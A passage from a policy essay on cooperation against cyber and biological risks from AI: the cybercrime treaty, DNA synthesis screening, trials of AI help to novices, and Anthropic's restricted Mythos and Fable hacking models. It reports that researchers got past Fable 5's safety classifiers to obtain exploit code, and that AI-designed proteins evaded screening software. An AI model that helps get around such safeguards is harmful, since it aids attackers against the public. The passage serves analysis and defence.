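Human Rights Watch and 18 other groups urged governments not to sign the convention. In their *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), they object that each government decides for itself which acts carry a four-year sentence. Many countries punish criticism of the government, peaceful protest, same-sex relationships or investigative journalism severely enough to qualify. The convention has no procedure for suspending a member that persistently abuses it. The groups also thought Vietnam was a poor host for the signing ceremony because it was jailing people for online criticism.

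Defenders of the convention can cite its grounds for refusing a request and an article that forbids members to interpret it as permitting the suppression of free expression. But the grounds for refusal help a critic only if the government holding the evidence wants to protect that person. If two repressive governments both dislike an exiled journalist, neither has reason to refuse. They could cooperate without a treaty, but the convention would give them a regular procedure and some respectability. The Budapest Convention also allows members to share electronic evidence of crimes, with no four-year threshold. A technology industry representative quoted in The Jakarta Post's *More than 60 UN members sign cybercrime treaty opposed by rights groups* (2025) preferred it partly because it comes with guidance on respecting rights.

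Technology companies also worried that governments could prosecute people who look for security flaws in order to get them fixed. The convention exempts authorised testers from the offence of supplying hacking tools. It has no similar exemption for entering a system without permission, although members may choose to criminalise such entry only when its purpose is dishonest, as Azerbaijan did when it joined. In a country without that limit, someone who used an AI tool to enter a bank's system uninvited and then reported the flaw could face prosecution.

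Russia originally wanted a much broader treaty, which would have covered extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities. Negotiators left those crimes out, but the dispute has resumed before the convention is in force. In January 2027 governments will meet to consider an additional protocol. Anjum and Abdalla report that Russia has proposed adding extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content, along with a catch-all for other harmful acts committed with computers. China wants to outlaw deliberately spreading false information with AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have asked for evidence that existing law is inadequate before anyone creates new crimes. Additions like these could turn a narrow agreement into the broader treaty that many of its members had refused.

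### Russia's arrest of the REvil gang

REvil was a mostly Russian-speaking gang that sold and used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2021 the meat company JBS paid the gang $11 million, and an attack through the software company Kaseya affected as many as 1,500 businesses. President Biden pressed President Putin to act, and American officials began passing information about suspects to Moscow.

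On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, raided 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected members of the ransomware group REvil and seized cash, cryptocurrency and 20 luxury cars. The FSB said it had acted at the request of the United States. An American official said one of the suspects was responsible for the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which had interrupted fuel supplies along the East Coast.

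Russia invaded Ukraine 41 days later, and the contacts soon broke down. In April a Russian official said Washington had closed the channel. Russian prosecutors, who lacked American evidence about the attacks, built their case largely on payment card fraud. Courts eventually convicted eight men. In October 2024, four received sentences of four and a half to six years. In June 2025, the other four received five years but went free because they had already spent that long in custody or the equivalent.

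The arrests showed that Moscow could find these men when it wanted to. Its motive is less clear. Russian troops were already massing near Ukraine, and the Kremlin may have made the arrests to show Washington what it would lose by opposing an invasion. Cooperation of this kind is also unusually easy to break off. A prosecutor whose evidence is in another country needs that country's help until the trial is over, whereas guards can protect a fenced uranium store without continuing foreign help.

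### Hackers who work for governments

An agreement against non-state hackers has to distinguish them from government hackers, but some criminals also hack for governments. In 2017 the United States charged two FSB officers with paying criminals to help steal data on about 500 million Yahoo accounts. One of the criminals, Alexsey Belan, was already on the FBI's list of most wanted hackers. The officers belonged to the FSB unit that served as the FBI's contact point in Moscow for cybercrime, so an American request for Belan's arrest would have gone to the unit whose officers were accused of paying him.

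Governments also protect hackers whose crimes were purely private. In a 2024 prisoner exchange, Russia got back Roman Seleznev, who was serving 27 years in the United States for stealing and selling payment card data. North Korea's government itself steals. The FBI blamed it for taking about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, eight months before North Korea signed the UN convention. The Chinese groups that FireEye studied included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and the company often could not tell how far the state directed them. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* argues that AI language models and instant translation make it easier for security agencies and criminal groups in Russia, China, Iran and North Korea to coordinate.

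Resolution 1540's test, whether someone acts under a state's lawful authority, works badly for hackers because a government can decide afterwards whether they had that authority. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps files on government employees, disclosed that intruders had taken the records of about 22 million people. American officials suspected Chinese intelligence. The Chinese government said the culprits were ordinary criminals and that it had arrested them, but American officials had no good way to check whether the people arrested were responsible.

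In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers whom Beijing regarded as servants of the state. In April 2025 police in the Chinese city of Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list for hacking the Asian Winter Games. A joint register of cybercriminals would be hard to agree on, because each government might name the other's staff.

An agreement could avoid some of this by specifying which acts are forbidden rather than who is forbidden to commit them. For instance, two governments might agree that nobody should hold a hospital's files for ransom, and that the government whose territory an attack comes from must help stop it. The victim would not have to prove who employed the attacker. UN experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed on something similar in a 2015 report, which said that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful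 acts online. Obama and Xi welcomed the report at their summit. But the norm is voluntary, and governments that ignore it have seldom faced serious consequences.

### What partial cooperation can still do

Supporters of cooperation reply that it can hurt criminals even if it does not reach all of them. A gang that is safe in Russia, which refuses to extradite its citizens, still rents servers elsewhere, moves money through foreign exchanges and recruits people who travel. Polish police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, the Ukrainian behind the Kaseya attack, when he crossed into Poland in October 2021. Poland extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison.

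In February 2024 police from ten countries seized 34 servers belonging to LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang. Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, estimated that ransom payments fell 35 per cent, from $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024. More victims were also refusing to pay, so the drop was not all due to the police. LockBit had a new website within a week, and its alleged leader remains in Russia. As in Arce and Sandler's weaker-link cases, one lax country did not cancel the other countries' efforts.

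Cheap AI weakens this reply somewhat. Recent AI-assisted attacks suggest that a model can increasingly do the work of several skilled hackers. If so, a gang needs fewer recruits and loses less when the police catch one. Its need to collect and launder money has changed much less, so investigators may do better to concentrate on that.

The prospects for cooperation are best when a gang robs citizens of both countries, as online fraud centres in Southeast Asia have done on a large scale. In October 2025 the United States charged Chen Zhi, the Chinese-born head of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running such centres, and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. Cambodia arrested him the following January and sent him to China, which also wanted him, so American prosecutors had the bitcoin but not the defendant. One of China's state cybersecurity agencies had already accused the United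 States of obtaining the bitcoin by hacking.

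## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A company that makes DNA to order can turn away a dangerous customer without knowing whether the customer works for a government. Screening therefore avoids much of the difficulty that governments have in telling criminal hackers from state hackers. A contagious pathogen also threatens countries more evenly than hacking does.

Machines assemble synthetic DNA from a sequence typed into a computer. Laboratories buy it for research on vaccines, cancer and crops, but someone could also use it to rebuild a known virus or make a new one. Chan, writing for Brookings, singled out biological weapons as an especially worrying use of AI.

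### How much AI helps a novice

Small groups have rarely managed a biological attack. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, tried several times in the early 1990s and failed. AI might supply the expertise such groups have lacked, and two trials published in February 2026 tested how much difference AI makes.

In the first, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how. Everyone had four hours of training in using large language models (LLMs), and the organisers then randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet. The other half could also use leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous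 requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the whole workflow, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Its authors work for Sentinel Bio, which helped pay for the trial. The result suggests some benefit, but the same people attempted all the tasks, so the AI group could have come out ahead on most of them just by being slightly more able.

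The second trial used only computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training and some programming experience attempted longer coding tasks. Participants with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four sets of questions that both groups answered.

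Anthropic got a similar result when it tested its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using the model scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice acquire such a weapon. OpenAI took the same precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence of such a danger. By 2026 several developers had released models with extra safeguards for the same reason.

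The trials disagree mainly because they measured different things. AI greatly improved what novices could work out on paper, but in mid-2025 it did little to increase the number who could complete a project in the laboratory. The laboratory result gives some support to people who think manual skill is the main obstacle. Developers have generally treated the uncertainty as a reason for caution, and the IFP essay predicts that this null result will probably be the last of its kind. Both trials appeared too late to be covered in the *International AI Safety Report*. The laboratory result is already weak evidence about what a novice could do with today's models.

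### Why DNA is a good place to check

Even with excellent advice, an attacker needs physical material. Sentinel Bio and its research partners compared more than 200 possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and judged synthetic DNA the most promising. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires it. A supplier can also see from an order who wants the DNA and what it encodes, but would learn almost nothing about a buyer's purpose from an order for pipettes. Long, accurate DNA is hard to make, so relatively few companies sell it.

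Price no longer stops many people from buying synthetic DNA. According to IFP, the synthetic DNA for one small virus cost $300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than $1,000 today. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, which is one reason some companies see little point in screening orders.

### From order to shipment

The company first checks the customer. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, found agreement across recent guidance that a company should verify every customer's identity and look more closely at anyone who orders a "sequence of concern", one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The company should confirm that such a customer and their intended use are legitimate. If the buyer is a reseller, it should also find out who will receive the DNA.

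Software then compares the sequence with a database of known dangers. Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues explain in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) that it checks both the DNA itself and the protein the DNA would produce. The protein check is necessary because different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein.

If the software finds a match, a person reviews it. Suppose a university team orders part of a dangerous virus for a vaccine project. The reviewer can look up the team's publications, ask the university's biosafety officer about the project and approve the order. If the same order came from someone with no laboratory and no convincing explanation, the company should refuse it and tell the authorities.

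Reviewing customers costs more than comparing sequences. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so a human check could add 20 per cent to the cost of a new customer's first small order, while an AI-assisted check would add less than 2 per cent. IFP also reports an estimate that each £1 spent on mandatory screening in Britain would save society £3.50 by helping to prevent pandemics.

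### How much of the market is covered

Nobody knows exactly how much synthetic DNA is screened. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, about 10 per cent, have screening that outsiders can identify. But some companies screen without announcing it, and large companies are more likely to screen. EBRC, an American research consortium, judged in *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) that companies following recognised guidance probably made most of the world's synthetic DNA, while a "nontrivial amount" came from companies with poor screening or none.

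Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen customers and sequences. In a test with a fictitious customer, however, nearly all the suppliers approached, including most of the consortium members, shipped material they should have questioned. Other experts disputed the test's method, but IFP says several unpublished studies also found screening inadequate.

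The rules in the four largest Western and Chinese jurisdictions differ a good deal.

| Jurisdiction | Position in late 2026 | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| China | No national screening rule | Nobody, though some large companies screen voluntarily |
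| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every company making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU, if the act passes |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since 2024, with a law under consideration | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary |

The American policy is the most developed. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, explains that suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. They must use a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. The previous framework,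 from 2024, let suppliers attest to their own compliance.

Privately funded buyers remain outside the policy. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that they carry out a quarter of American research on human pathogens. Bills in both houses of Congress could extend screening to them. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of DNA companies, signed an open letter asking for a legal requirement (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Companies that screen have a commercial reason to want one, because they lose business to rivals that don't. Funding may also be a problem, since NIST's new duties depend on it.

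The European proposal would go further than the American policy because it would cover private buyers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes the proposal's audits and its fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue. A law under discussion in Britain would require checks on customers and reports of suspicious activity, according to *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

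China has no equivalent, although BGI and Tsingke, two of its main suppliers, belong to the international consortium. Zhang surveyed Chinese companies for Tianjin University and reported in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2025) that they applied lower standards to domestic orders than to international ones. Some updated their databases only once a year, and many relied too heavily on the customer's identity. Profit margins were very low, and companies worried about the cost of mandatory screening. Zhang and two colleagues have also called for China to build its own national screening system soon.

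### Does one careless supplier undo the rest?

DNA screening looks like a weakest-link problem, because an attacker whom one company refuses can try another. Zakaria and colleagues largely agree, arguing that the least strict combination of checks available determines how well everyone is protected. They add that careless companies can charge less and deliver faster, which rewards lax screening.

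IFP argues that screening can deter attackers even if only some suppliers do it. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. In cities that introduced LoJack, fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, but car theft fell sharply because thieves could not tell which cars did. Similarly, an attacker who does not know which suppliers screen risks an investigation with every order.

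Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of suppliers screen, each of them catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders, and an attacker chooses a supplier at random for each order. Screening stops an order with probability *x* = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the first order succeeds 28 per cent of the time. If the attacker can keep trying after each refusal, an order will eventually get through. But if each refusal has a probability *s* of ending the attacker's efforts, because the police make an arrest or the attacker gives up, the overall chance of success is (1 − *x*)/(1 − *x*(1 − *s*)). With *s* at one half, that is 44 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if only 20 per cent of suppliers screened.

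Reporting suspicious orders is very important, since an attacker who is only refused can try another supplier. The result also assumes that the attacker does not know which companies screen. One who did know would succeed every time, whether the companies that do not screen were 80 per cent of the market or 5 per cent. IFP therefore advises against publishing lists of suppliers that screen. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the American government plans to publish one anyway, because grant recipients have to know which suppliers they may use. A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove much of this conflict.

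IFP's more elaborate model suggests that screening does little until about 50 to 60 per cent of suppliers take part, and IFP recommends a target of 80 per cent. By its count, China has 33 per cent of the roughly 200 companies that sell gene-length DNA, the United States has 25 per cent and the EU has 11 per cent. Chinese participation matters so much because American and European laws together would reach only 36 per cent of these companies, while adding China would raise the figure to 69 per cent.

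These are shares of the number of companies, and they may exaggerate China's importance. The Chinese market was about an eighth of the world total by value in 2023, according to Zhang's figures. The United States can also influence foreign companies through its buyers, who make 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases, according to Mehta and Hopkins. IFP mentions a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

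Such pressure has less effect on sales inside China. A Chinese company could screen American orders carefully to keep its American customers and continue to fill domestic orders with little scrutiny, much as Zhang found. Americans would still be exposed to any outbreak that followed. India has a similar gap, since it controls exports of some genetic material but requires no screening of domestic sales. *India's DNA synthesis landscape* ranks the country third in the number of companies offering custom DNA.

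Governments could also warn each other about customers whom DNA suppliers have refused, much as Chan proposes for the misuse of AI models. Otherwise a customer refused in Boston could order from a company in Shanghai the next day. Mehta and Hopkins note that mistrust between the United States and China makes this harder. Christine Wormuth of NTI wants biosecurity to rank high on the agenda of the two countries' AI talks. Each country could adopt a screening law without waiting for the other, and neither would have to reveal anything about its AI models.

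### Machines in the laboratory and proteins designed by AI

Benchtop synthesizers let laboratories make DNA themselves instead of ordering it from a supplier. They are still fairly uncommon, but they are getting better at making long sequences. Under the new American policy, a machine bought with federal money must not run any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the policy (王, 2026), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the policy covers only new machines. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back old ones but don't have to. IFP thinks building in controls now would be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later, but it could find nobody working on the problem full time.

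AI creates a different gap. Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known dangers, so it may miss a protein that has the same function as a dangerous one but an unfamiliar sequence. In 2025 researchers from Microsoft and other organisations reported in *Science* that AI design tools could produce such sequences on a computer and that screening software missed some of them. The researchers told the software's makers before publishing, and the makers issued patches that closed most of the gap. Laboratory tests on harmless proteins suggested that a redesigned protein often fails to work as intended.

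*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes a later, harder test in which four of the patched tools were given only short pieces of redesigned sequences. Two performed well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The episode is an encouraging model for cooperation because specialists found and repaired a weakness without publishing instructions for exploiting it. Horvitz still calls for new methods because the design tools will keep improving.

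Suppliers could screen orders by predicting what a sequence would do instead of checking what it looks like. Kato and colleagues describe several techniques for this but say that companies need to validate them before using them routinely. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, in which Google DeepMind showed that an AI tool can put a hidden watermark in the proteins it designs. A watermark could help a supplier recognise AI-designed proteins, but an attacker could use a tool that doesn't add one.

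For now, IFP considers companies that do no screening a more urgent problem than AI-designed sequences. NSCEB, an American commission on biotechnology, doubted in *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024) that any screening system would stop a sophisticated attacker, who could make DNA without a commercial supplier. Gronvall adds that there are other ways to alter a pathogen, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Screening is most useful against less skilled people, whom AI might help most.

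### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits biological agents in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Whether an activity is legal therefore depends on its purpose. A government may grow a deadly bacterium to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon, and an inspector who found it would have to work out which was intended. Vaccine factories and weapons programmes can use the same equipment, and a laboratory can destroy its cultures before an inspection and regrow them later from a tiny sample.

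Politics made the Biological Weapons Convention even harder to verify. When states negotiated it, the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. The United States had already renounced biological weapons and thought they had little military use. The Soviet Union then joined the convention and secretly built an enormous weapons programme. In 1995 member states began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant sites and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing biodefence work and companies' trade secrets, and the negotiations collapsed. Members resumed discussing verification in a working group in 2022, but the convention still has no inspectorate. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

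Screening can work without such a system because it deals with private purchases. A government can require its own companies to check their customers without having to judge a rival's intentions. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that screening is consistent with the convention and does not hamper peaceful research. It proposes that members recognise this explicitly and set up an initiative with companies and other experts to develop good practice.

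Somebody still has to verify that the companies screen properly. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points out that there is no agreed way to do this, which lets companies make claims that nobody can confirm and discourages regulators from enforcing anything. Verifying screening is much easier than inspecting a weapons programme, because a DNA company sells to outsiders. A tester can place a suspicious order and see how the company responds, without entering a laboratory or learning a trade secret. NIST is to test American suppliers and screening systems in this way.

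Two governments could agree to accept each other's test results, or let an independent body test companies in both countries. They would need to arrange this in advance, since an unannounced American test order in China could look like an attempt to buy a pathogen. They could build on ISO 20688-2, an international standard published in 2024 that sets out requirements for screening.

Screening would not restrain a government that wanted biological weapons, because it could make the DNA in its own laboratories. Mehta and Hopkins note that American intelligence agencies now say some countries have active offensive programmes. A pathogen could escape from such a programme, or an employee could steal it, without any commercial supplier receiving an order to screen.

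## Claude Mythos and the control of access to AI hacking tools

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, its best hacking tool, and said it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic instead decides customer by customer who can use it, as DNA suppliers do with their products. Brookings calls the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart US–China talks on AI risk. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the announcement heightened concern at high levels in both countries.

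Mythos Preview found zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, and wrote exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, it did both without human help in every major operating system and web browser. These are the two main abilities a hacker needs, but defenders want them too, because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

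### Project Glasswing and its members

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give selected defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, all American. They include Microsoft, Google, the chipmaker Nvidia, the security firm CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its model.

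On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to join, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

The project included no Chinese institutions, according to Brookings. A Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. China Mobile has about a billion customers, so it would easily have qualified if access had depended only on how many people an attack could hurt.

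### Fable 5 and the American export order

Because Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, paying customers also couldn't use it for more ordinary tasks, such as programming. Anthropic therefore decided to sell the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. On 9 June it released this version, Claude Fable 5, for general use, and released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing members.

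Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for signs of dangerous hacking work and block the model from responding when they find any. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the boundary would still be some way from anything dangerous.

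Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable or Mythos. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no immediate way to reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

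Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government recalled products on such grounds. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order took a product away from customers around the world without denying attackers anything they could not get elsewhere.

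The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It was unclear whether answering a question over the internet counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives the weights.

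Friendly governments also lost access. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch". A member of parliament in Singapore asked how the government would secure access against further American restrictions. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that frontier models were helpful for specific purposes such as advanced research.

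The US government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, reportedly about 100, use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Sobhan reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

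Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating their return with the government. This probably explains why Brookings wrote in mid-July that Washington continued to restrict the model to approved American users, although the formal controls had ended. By November Anthropic had a more regular system, described in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, under which security teams and life scientists could apply for the newest version through verification programmes.

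### How large the advance was

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Outside tests support its claims about writing exploits better than its claims about finding flaws.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on carrying out a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task from first reconnaissance to full takeover that the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the simulated company had no staff looking for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The test shows a danger to small, poorly defended networks, but it doesn't show how the model would do against a well-guarded bank.

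Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI found it much harder to tell how much Mythos had improved the search for flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws in May 2026 was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had just paid for an enormous search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement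 about which flaws mattered.

If other developers merely kept to the trend, they would match Mythos Preview by about November 2026. That would give defenders seven months to repair the world's software, which is not long. In June, Anthropic expected that many companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. The value of keeping the model from the public therefore depends on how many repairs defenders finish before others catch up.

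Glasswing's members have found flaws much faster than they have fixed them. The first members reported more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck. The security firm VulnCheck later reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. It counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 per cent were therefore marked as fixed, although some of the reports may have been recent.

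### More attacks, or new kinds of attack

Criminals have increased their attacks without Mythos. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC found them using familiar methods with cheap or illegally resold models, and that it thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw.

Reported breaches rose much more sharply in Japan. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, but the total does not show how many. One break-in at a supplier can also lead dozens of its customers to file reports.

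On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). This suggests that the infrastructure attacks the NCSC forecast have already begun, though a campaign that targets a power company may never interrupt its electricity supply.

According to VulnCheck, researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and AI accounts for most of the increase. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) adds that the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent. The number of exploited flaws has therefore about doubled, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400. However, most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and somebody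 can fix a flaw once it is recorded.

So far this is mainly evidence of more attacks, and a government can do a lot about those whatever its rivals do, such as making hospitals install updates, keep backups and require a second proof of identity at login. But updates cannot stop an attack on a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. Spy agencies have long been able to mount such attacks, but few criminals could find the flaws or afford to buy them. A model like Mythos could let ordinary gangs mount them too, which would be a new kind of danger for most victims even if the technique is old. Access controls are more useful against that danger than against current attacks, for which criminals already have the tools.

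### Shutting out criminals and a rival's defenders

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as a differential access programme, meant to give defenders a dangerous tool before attackers can get it. This works well when everyone agrees who the defenders are. A security engineer at a Chinese state bank protects millions of people's savings, but American officials may worry that the Chinese government could demand the tool or anything the engineer finds with it.

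Chinese users still benefit indirectly from Glasswing. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, a Chinese hospital that uses the same software can install the fix. The project probably does little for software that Chinese companies write mainly for Chinese customers. Once a fix is published, attackers can also compare the old and new versions to work out what the flaw was. A model that writes exploits quickly makes this more dangerous for anyone who is slow to update.

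Both governments also want some flaws to stay unfixed. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years without telling the company. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had issued a fix that many users had not yet installed. In May, ransomware called WannaCry used the exploit to attack more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

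American officials now use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, weighing its usefulness for spying against the danger to the public. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and has restricted people from sharing undisclosed flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. Microsoft judged in 2022 that the Chinese rule had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of zero-days.

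Even arguments for talks can reflect a wish to exploit the other side's flaws. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing quoted by Chow, argued that without AI talks the United States would cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploiting them. Her remarks would give Chinese officials who read them good reason to say very little at the next meeting.

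AI could make secret software flaws less valuable to governments. In 2017 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, studied a private collection of exploits for such flaws and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of the flaws each year. At that rate, a flaw has about a 25 per cent chance of becoming public within five years. If AI raised the annual rate to 50 per cent, the five-year chance would be 97 per cent, and a government that kept a flaw secret would be leaving its own citizens exposed for an advantage that would soon disappear. But governments can also use AI to find replacements, and might exploit each flaw sooner, so Werbach's doubt that either country will give up this kind of spying still looks justified.

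### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the main American standards for post-quantum encryption, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers.

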